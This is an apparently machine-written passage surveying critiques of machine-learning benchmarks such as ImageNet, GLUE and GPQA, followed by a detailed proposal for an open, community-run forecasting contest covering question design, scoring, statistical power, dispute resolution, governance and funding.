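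They then trained nine important network designs, ranging from AlexNet to models of the 2020s, from scratch on the new pictures. They gave every design the same budget for training and tuning so that they could not favour the ones they expected to perform best.

The nine designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy was much lower, from roughly 40% for AlexNet to 60% for the best network, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the best network was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both. Salaudeen and Hardt conclude that ImageNet may not be special as a benchmark except in its size and variety. Even its carefully checked labels seem to have been unnecessary for ranking the designs.

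The experiment shows that the same improvements would have shown up on a different dataset, but not that researchers would have made them without ImageNet, because many of these designs came from people trying to do well on it. The new dataset depended on a huge web collection and on language software that did not exist in 2012. At that time, paying people to sort pictures was probably the practical way to build a dataset this large.

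ImageNet's size does seem to have mattered. Salaudeen and Hardt cite an earlier study that retrained networks on smaller, older datasets and found that their ranking did not fully carry over. If the field had kept using those datasets, it might have favoured different designs.

A higher rank on ImageNet may also bring little practical benefit. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023) examined six datasets collected for practical purposes. On four of them, a ten-point gain on ImageNet came with a gain of less than half a point, at least for network designs newer than VGG (2014). On the other two, the gain was about 1.1 points for photos from wildlife cameras and 2.9 points for microscope images of proteins. On several datasets, extra training data or other task-specific changes helped more than a newer network. ImageNot is a broad collection of everyday pictures,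 so tests on it could not have shown this.

### What a ranking can stand for

Hardt and Recht defend benchmarks mainly as a way to rank methods. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, which describes the work of Hardt's department, calls benchmarks the only mechanism that moderates a field where researchers otherwise experiment as they like. In this view, a benchmark works as a social norm under which researchers may try any method but all accept the same test of whether it is better.

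That norm is useful only if the rankings are reliable. The evidence for image recognition is good, since programs ranked in nearly the same order on Recht and colleagues' new test images and on ImageNot. Liao and colleagues report that years of reusing the same test data did little damage to the question-answering test SQuAD or the Netflix Prize.

Raji and colleagues raise a different objection, which applies even when a benchmark's rankings are reliable. They argue that no dataset can measure a general ability such as "visual understanding", because every dataset contains a limited set of examples that somebody chose. Their paper's title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that supposedly holds everything in the whole wide world. It has rooms for carrots and for "Things You Find On a Wall", and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

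Raji and colleagues say that the tasks in general benchmarks are just as arbitrary, because their creators used whatever data they could easily get. They contrast these benchmarks with the common task framework of the 1980s, which tested narrow, practical jobs such as transcribing speech. They grant that GLUE could in principle test one kind of generality, the ability to apply what a program learned about language in one task to another.

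Even within a narrow task, a score can fail to measure what people care about. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that about 20% of ImageNet's pictures have more than one plausible label. Suppose a program's five guesses for a picture of a dog in a street are two kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign. All five are reasonable, but the program gets no credit if the official label is another breed.

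Judging by the announcements Baack and colleagues collected, Raji and colleagues' warning has had little effect. GPQA Diamond, one of the most popular tests of general knowledge, covers only chemistry (47%), physics (43%) and biology (10%). Its creators wanted difficult questions for research on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Developers also describe the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench tests programming, but developers presented it as a coding test in only 53.7% of the announcements that used it, and in others they called it a test of reasoning or of agents.

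The defence based on rankings is also weaker for language models. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, in a 2026 conference paper listed by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, report that existing benchmarks give contradictory rankings even when they are meant to test similar skills. The networks compared on ImageNet all learned from the same pictures, but each language model has its own training data. Stable rankings in image recognition are therefore poor evidence that a leaderboard of commercial language models is equally trustworthy.

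### What competition does to a field

Netflix offered $1 million for a program that could predict customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own. In June 2009 a team led by AT&T researchers reached the target by combining 104 algorithms, but Netflix never put the winning program into service. Its engineers thought the extra accuracy didn't justify the work. Netflix had also launched streaming in 2007, so it could see what people watched and when they stopped, which was more useful than their ratings. For Orr and Kang, the case shows that leaderboard scores measure progress towards a target, but not how much work the solution would take to use or whether the target still matters.

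*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of research on the flaws of benchmarks, argues more broadly that commercial competition puts top scores ahead of wider social concerns. Baack and colleagues found that none of the 231 benchmarks in their collection tested for bias, safety or potential harm. But they looked only at launch announcements, and developers usually report such tests in separate technical documents.

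Campolo focuses more on how competition affects researchers' sense of time. The linguist Mark Liberman compared the cycle of training and testing to gambling and called it addictive, because every attempt gets an immediate score. Campolo suggests that this cycle keeps researchers' attention on the current record and leads them to expect the same run of small improvements to continue. Campolo also notes that test results can't explain why a field chose one task over another.

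Campolo presents the point about time as a hypothesis, and the history of benchmarks supports only part of it. AlexNet and AlphaFold2 were abrupt breaks with what came before, and about a fifth of the score series that Ott and colleagues sorted jumped suddenly after a long flat period. Competition on a benchmark evidently doesn't prevent such breaks. The loss of interest in neural networks in the 1990s is better evidence for the hypothesis. It was partly due to near-ties on tests such as MNIST, which showed how the methods compared at the time but not which one had more room to improve.

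## How an open, community-governed forecasting suite could be built

Nobody has published a full plan for a forecasting suite that its users and competitors would run together, but several proposals cover parts of one. The closest is at the end of Good Judgment's reply to the July 2026 claim that AI had reached parity on ForecastBench. Good Judgment wants a continuing contest with several question formats and time horizons, on topics that public and private decision makers nominate. An open dashboard would show the forecasts and track the most accurate forecasters, human or AI. The outline is one paragraph long and doesn't cover ownership, disputes or money. Good Judgment could not credibly run such a contest alone because of its commercial interest.

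*Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes more detailed rules for a shared archive of AI test results. Contributors add records, community reviewers check them, and a core group of maintainers settles disagreements. Large changes need a written proposal that the community can review. Nobody can alter an accepted record, so corrections and retractions appear alongside the original. When two sources gave different results for the language model LLaMA, the archive kept both and marked the discrepancy.

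Terraform and Goldhaber's *AI Forecasting Infrastructure* introduces two ways to deal with disputes over wording: a council of AI researchers to help resolve technical questions, and an open dictionary that fixes the meaning of AI terms.

*Foresight Arena* (2026) tries to remove the need to trust an organiser. It records results on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single operator can edit, so any reader can recalculate the scores. Readers can use the ledger to verify what a forecaster submitted and when, but not whether a question was clear or worth asking. Organisers could get much of the same benefit more simply by publishing a hash of every forecast at the deadline, as PeerBench does with its questions.

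The people who would have to agree on a suite already meet. The workshop *Forecasting as a New Frontier of Intelligence*, held in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, had organisers from both ForecastBench and Prophet Arena. Its invited speakers included Philip Tetlock and staff of the prediction market Kalshi, the forecasting company Mantic and the investment firm Bridgewater.

The table separates the parts of a possible design that rest on a published proposal from those inferred from the history of other benchmarks.

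| Part | Published proposal | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Decision makers nominate topics (Good Judgment) and programs draft questions (Bosse and colleagues) | Paid reviewers and fixed shares for each subject |
| Tracks | Several formats and horizons (Good Judgment) | A track of questions that no public market covers |
| Scores | A marked score for copying the market (Dominus) | No combined score across tracks |
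| Disputes | An expert council and shared definitions (Terraform and Goldhaber) | Judges who do not see the forecasts |
| Governance | Three roles and permanent records (*Every Eval Ever*) | Limits on funders who compete, and a rule for retiring tracks |

### Who writes and reviews the questions

Good Judgment takes its topics from decision makers because forecasting otherwise risks becoming "a parlor game". *Request for Proposals*, from the charitable funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also asks for forecasts that help someone decide what to do. If a candidate's chance of winning an election rises from 45% to 60%, most organisations won't know what to do differently. A forecast of how many flu patients a region's hospitals will have in January is more useful, because the hospitals can use it to decide how many nurses they need.

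The people who nominate a question may know more about the answer than anyone else. If a ministry asks whether it will sign a contract by June, its staff should not compete on that question. Many of the most useful questions will be too sensitive to publish, so a public suite will have to do without them.

Programs can turn topics into precise questions, but people should review the drafts, because experts judged a quarter of the sampled questions from Bosse and colleagues' system to be dull or flawed. The reviewers should probably be paid, because BIG-bench's volunteers earned authorship for writing tasks but had little reason to maintain them.

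The organisers also have to decide how many questions each subject gets. Paleka and colleagues warn that forecasting platforms favour topics that competitive forecasters find interesting. ImageNet was lopsided too, with 120 breeds of dog, but networks trained on it learned visual features that were useful for other pictures. Paleka and colleagues see little evidence of a similar benefit from forecasting benchmarks. The organisers could set each subject's share before a round begins and publish results by subject.

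The suite should report results for questions about AI progress separately, because a good average over all subjects could mislead someone who wants forecasts about AI. Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year.

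The organisers should also limit the number of questions whose answers are nearly certain. Dominus found that half of ForecastBench's market questions were priced within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Forecasters rarely differ much on these questions, so including them does little to show who is better.

### Short questions, numbers and market prices

Most questions should resolve within about three months, or developers will have replaced their programs before the scores arrive. Developers also need faster feedback, so the suite could replay past questions for practice, without ranking anyone on them.

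Numerical questions need their own track, because an average over all question types would hide whether bots perform differently on them. In spring 2026, Metaculus found that its team of bots scored 2.5 points below the professionals on yes-or-no questions and 5.0 points below on multiple-choice ones, but 3.5 points above them on continuous quantities. Only nine questions were multiple-choice and 21 were continuous, so these differences may be due to chance.

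Testing forecasters without access to market prices is harder. ForecastBench's Baseline leaderboard does this, but the Forecasting Research Institute told Dominus that it plans to retire that leaderboard. A rule against looking up prices would be nearly impossible to enforce on agents that search the web. The organisers could instead write questions that no public market covers, and give entrants a day or less to answer so that a market has little time to appear. Forecasts on these questions could not be compared with a market price, so the suite would also need questions that markets do cover.

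### Conditional questions

A conditional question asks about one event on the assumption that another happens. For example, if the central bank raises interest rates in March, will unemployment exceed 5% by December? If the bank does not raise rates, the organisers cancel the question. When the condition has a 20% chance, they have to write five questions, on average, for each one they can score. They can avoid this waste by also asking whether unemployment will exceed 5% if the bank does not raise rates, since one of the two questions can always be scored.

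Even then, they can't check the comparison that matters most to a decision maker. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of unemployment above 5% at 30% if rates rise and 15% if they don't. Rates will either rise or not, so only one of the two forecasts can be tested, and the 15-point difference between them can't be.

Something other than the decision may also cause the difference. Alexander gives the example of a bad economy that helps the Democrats win an election and then continues into the following year. A forecaster could correctly say that a bad economy that year is more likely if the Democrats win, although their victory did not cause it. One remedy is to ask an AI about many combinations of circumstances and compare cases that differ only in who wins. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person but feasible for a program. Alexander knows of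 no study of how well this works, and only one of the combinations can happen, so forecasts for the others cannot be checked against outcomes.

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem by using a strategy game, which researchers can replay with one decision changed. Randomised trials would bring a causal track closer to real life. In a trial, chance decides who gets a medicine or a cash grant, so a forecast of the result is a causal forecast that the organisers can score. The organisers would have to choose trials whose results nobody has seen yet. Such trials would cover medicine and some social policy, but not wars or elections.

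### Long horizons

Some of the forecasts people most want are about events that may be decades away or may never happen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) publishes weekly AI forecasts of catastrophic risks, including how those risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. A contest could not sensibly rank such forecasts. If one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1% chance by 2036, another gives it 5%, and the catastrophe does not happen, their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.0025. The forecaster who said 1% gets the better score, but the catastrophe would probably not have happened even if its true chance was 5%.

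The organisers can score part of a long-term contest early. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and finds superforecasters and subject experts about equally accurate. However, accuracy over three years may not carry over to thirty-year forecasts. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) cautions that even excellent forecasters are not ideally suited to long-term questions.

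An early score could be more informative if the near-term questions were chosen for their bearing on long-term outcomes. In an experiment with "conditional trees", the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 24 people to find questions that bear on long-term risks from AI. A suite could score forecasts on questions like these as they resolve, and store the long-term forecasts without ranking them. Storage needs planning, since some ForecastBench forecasts will not resolve until 2034 and, according to Karger and colleagues, the benchmark's founding grant covers only three years.

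### One score or several

GLUE's single overall score helped it spread, but it also let one tiny task influence which program passed the human score. A forecasting suite would do better to publish a separate score for each track. Companies would then advertise whichever track they won, as they already do with other benchmarks. The organisers can't stop that, but they can show each entrant's results in all tracks on one page.

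Each score should be proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. Trading profit is a poor substitute because, as *Foresight Arena* points out, it depends not only on accuracy but also on the timing and size of a forecaster's bets and on how much risk the forecaster will take. A forecaster who bets a little on good forecasts can earn less than one who bets everything on a lucky guess.

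The ranking also has to account for entrants who skip questions, so Metaculus ranks bots by total points. In spring 2026 the bot futuresearch came 41st, with an average that would have put it in the top five, because it had answered only 51 of 297 questions. ForecastBench records missing forecasts as 50%, requires at least 95% coverage and adjusts scores for question difficulty. In simulations that Dominus cites, rankings by the adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with the true ranking, against 0.64 for the plain Brier score. The institute was testing its own method, but the adjusted score looks like a reasonable default.

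Good Judgment wants forecasters to keep updating their forecasts, and the IARPA tournament rewarded this by scoring them daily. Daily scoring would now favour programs, because they can easily check the news every hour and a person can't. The suite could compare people with programs on forecasts submitted by a single deadline, and keep a separate daily ranking for anyone who wants to update.

Each track should also show what some simple methods would have scored:

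- Always answering 50%.
- Using the rate at which similar events happened in the past.
- Copying the market price, where there is one.

A human panel is the most expensive reference point and the hardest to replace. It should answer the same questions as the programs in the same season, like Metaculus's professional forecasters do.

The Financial Times compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US interest rate decisions starting in November 2024. According to Good Judgment, the AI did about as well as the market, and superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on such decisions. But the US central bank holds eight scheduled meetings a year, so the test included only about 14 decisions, all on one subject.

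### How many questions it takes

In spring 2026, Metaculus's bot team averaged 1.25 points below the professionals over 99 questions, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The interval extends 3.62 points to each side, which for 99 questions is 1.98 standard errors, so the standard error is about 1.82 points. Multiplying by √99 gives the standard deviation of scores on single questions, about 18 points. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

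Suppose the true gap is 1.25 points, and the organisers want an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. The number of questions they need is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*s*/*d*)²

where *s* is the spread and *d* is the gap. This gives about 1,650 questions, or almost 17 times as many as Metaculus had.

The formula assumes independent questions. If the questions come in groups of five on the same topic, and scores within a group have a correlation of 0.2, the organisers need 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8 times as many questions, or about 3,000. At 99 questions a season and three seasons a year, that would take ten years, by which time none of the programs from the first season would still be in use.

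The table gives the smallest gap that a contest would have an 80% chance of detecting. A one-point gap means one team typically gave about 1% less probability to what happened.

| Questions | Smallest gap, independent questions | Smallest gap, groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 5.1 points | 6.9 points |
| 400 | 2.5 points | 3.4 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 2.2 points |
| 3,000 | 0.9 points | 1.2 points |

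In summer 2026 the gap was 0.26 points, which Wilson calls small compared with the variation between questions. If that variation were the same as in spring, detecting the gap would take about 38,000 questions. It makes more sense to decide in advance how large a gap would matter to users. If the threshold is 2 points, about 650 questions are enough if they are independent, or 1,160 if they come in groups of five.

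These numbers also assume that both teams answer the same questions. Suppose every event has a true chance of 70% and both teams say so. Each team's logarithmic score, on Metaculus's scale, would still vary by about 39 points from question to question because some events happen and others don't. On shared questions, this luck affects both teams equally and cancels out. If the teams answered separate sets, detecting a gap of 1.25 points would take about 15,000 questions per team. Comparing each team with the market price, as ForecastBench does, would remove much of the luck. If each team differed from the market about as much as Metaculus's two teams differed from each other, about 3,300 questions per team would be enough.

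Rankings of individual programs are no more precise. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the top ten bots averaged between 13.2 and 18.9 points, with intervals about 8.5 points wide. A leaderboard should therefore show entrants as tied when the data can't separate them.

Large improvements can also be inconclusive in a small test. In *From Forecast Scores to Auditable Benchmarks*, Wen and Gui describe a forecasting method that reduced the Brier score from 0.282 to 0.214 on 24 past events, but the difference was not statistically significant. They had also tried several comparisons, which makes a lucky result more likely. They recommend registering the analysis in advance, and a suite could require its own organisers to do this.

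### Who settles disputes

Programs can resolve most questions, and people can check the doubtful cases and a random sample. Forecasters would then have a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, to appeal to a panel of three experts.

One wrong ruling on a question's outcome can decide a close contest. If a forecaster gave the true outcome a 95% probability, the error adds 0.009 to the forecaster's average Brier score over 100 questions. That is about twice Cassi's lead over the superforecasters on ForecastBench's market questions.

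The panel should see the question and the evidence but not the forecasts, much as CASP's assessors see only group numbers. Its members should not compete in that track or bet on the outcome. The organisers should decide before a round what makes a question void, because cancelling it after the event will help some entrants and hurt others. If the panel reverses a ruling, the archive should keep both versions with the reasons, following *Every Eval Ever*.

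The main objection is that the people who understand a technical question best often work for an entrant. Shared definitions like those of Terraform and Goldhaber would reduce the number of disputes, but no set of definitions will cover every case. Sometimes the panel will have to rely on people who know less but have no stake in the result.

### Copying, influence and trade secrets

Entrants in a forecasting contest can't look up the answers in advance, but they can copy a market price or one another. Keeping all forecasts secret until the deadline prevents copying between entrants. Good Judgment's open dashboard could then show forecasts only after the deadline, as ForecastBench does.

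Entrants may also be able to change the outcomes they forecast. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, one of ForecastBench's sources, or report a problem on a GitHub project, and the *Impermanent* benchmark counts those reports. If an entrant gives an event 99%, a rival gives it 50%, and the entrant then makes it happen, the entrant gains 68 points on the rival on Metaculus's scale, or 0.7 points on average over 99 questions. That is more than half the spring gap between bots and professionals. The best protection is to reject questions that one person could easily influence. The organisers could also take data from official sources and disqualify entrants who interfere.

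Conditional questions create a less obvious incentive to misreport when a decision maker reads the forecasts. Suppose a city is choosing between two transport plans, and a forecaster knows a lot about the first but little about the second. The forecaster can gain by making the second look bad, because if the city then chooses the first, the organisers will score the well-informed forecast and cancel the dishonest one. Hiding the forecasts until the city decides removes this incentive but makes them useless for the decision. A suite meant to measure accuracy should hide them.

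Finally, good forecasters have commercial reasons to keep their methods secret. Astral Codex Ten expects AI forecasters to prove themselves by making large profits on prediction and stock markets, and publishing a profitable method lets others copy it. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the company Torchcast, which had the top three entries on the preliminary leaderboard in July 2026, uses a proprietary system. The winner of Metaculus's spring tournament published an overview of its bot but not the code, and the best open-source bot came 11th.

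According to Bastani and colleagues, ForecastBench encourages but does not require openness, by featuring entrants who share their code on its wiki. A forecasting suite could require all entrants to describe their methods briefly, as CASP does, and reserve prizes for those who publish enough for others to rebuild their systems. Some of the best companies would then compete without trying for a prize, or stay away. Losing a few of them would be acceptable if other researchers could learn from the winners.

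### Who would run it

A steering group of about nine people could choose the tracks and appoint the assessors. Three could come from organisations that use forecasts, three from universities, and three from the forecasters and bot makers, who would elect their own representatives. At least one member should be a statistician. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025), from a working group at MLCommons, argues that benchmarks should come from community efforts, but finds a widespread lack of expertise in designing them.

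As in CASP, assessors should not compete in the part they judge. The suite should also limit competitors' influence on the choice of tracks, which CASP's rules do not cover. Members with an entry could discuss the tracks but not vote on them. If all three elected members competed, six voters would remain, which is enough.

Companies that compete in the suite will probably have to provide some of its funding. To limit their influence, the suite could cap each entrant's contribution at, say, 10% of the budget and put the contributions into a common fund. Arena shows why a cap is needed, because it depends on continuing business from the developers it ranks. No funder should see questions early or have a say in rulings.

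The suite should publish its questions, rulings, forecasts and scoring code after each round under licences that allow reuse, as ForecastBench does for its code and data. Rule changes should go through public proposals and take effect in the next round. If someone finds a loophole like the one behind the bots' spiked curves on Metaculus, the organisers may have to act sooner, but they should apply the new rule only to questions that have not yet opened.

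Nobody knows the best possible score on a forecasting track, so it is hard to say when to retire one. It would be better to retire a track when two years of results are not enough to distinguish the leading programs from average ones, or when nobody uses the results, than when programs match human accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that ForecastBench is not saturated, since AI systems may go on to exceed superforecasters' accuracy. A few unchanged programs should keep running in every season to help show whether the questions have become easier.

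### Money for ten years

CASP and Metaculus give a rough idea of the cost. CASP's main grant was about $639,000 in the 2024 fiscal year, and Metaculus' *FutureEval* lists $175,000 a year in prizes. A suite that spent both amounts every year would need about $8.1 million over ten years.

A human panel would add about $500,000, assuming a rate of $60 an hour. Ten professionals would each spend half an hour on each of 1,650 questions, or 8,250 hours in all. Three such panels over the decade would bring the total to $9.6 million.

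Coefficient Giving planned to spend about that much, $8 million to $10 million, on its entire 2026 round for AI forecasting and sound reasoning. It expected typical grants of $100,000 to $1 million for six months to two years. In February 2026 it announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would probably support fewer projects than planned. The same funder, under its former name, pays for ForecastBench and also supported the work of Bosse and colleagues, so losing one donor affects several projects. QURI, a small research group that has worked on forecasting tools, notes that both the Forecasting Fund and the FTX Future Fund "closed fairly quickly".

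*Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* argues that donors are right to leave because, if forecasts were very useful, most of the money would go to forecasting teams or to markets on important questions instead of platforms and tools. Charging organisations a modest fee for each question they nominate to the suite could test this. If hardly anyone paid, that would support the criticism. de Neufville thinks part of the problem is that forecasts usually give a single probability, which decision makers often don't know how to use. They also need to know why an event is likely and what would change its chances.

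Another objection is that a prominent contest would speed up AI development. When Metaculus considered a yearly test of general AI with new tasks each time, one commenter worried that people are good at making numbers go up and would push AI systems to score higher. Coefficient Giving considered the same risk in its own funding and judged the net effect more likely to be positive, partly because the sums were small. That argument would be weaker for a suite that became the standard test for every large AI company.

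### One suite or several

A single suite would make results easy to compare and would need only one human panel. It would also be easier to enter. Seven of the top ten bot makers in Metaculus's spring tournament were hobbyists, and few of them would have time to adapt a bot to five contests.

But if there were only one suite, a mistake in it would affect everyone who relied on it. The 2026 parity results from ForecastBench and Metaculus are more convincing together than either is alone, because the two tests used different questions, scores and human forecasters. Separate organisers can also try different rules, and if one closes, as Papers with Code did, the others continue.

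The epidemic hubs offer a model for a compromise, because their common format lets many groups contribute to the same forecasts. The organisers of several forecasting contests could share a file format, definitions and a human panel, but write their own questions and make their own rulings. A bot could then enter every contest with the same code. If five organisers each contributed 110 questions to each of three seasons a year, they would have the 1,650 questions in one year. The questions would probably also be less closely related than if one organiser had chosen them all. If one contest's results differed sharply from the others', the organisers could start by checking its questions and rulings for mistakes.
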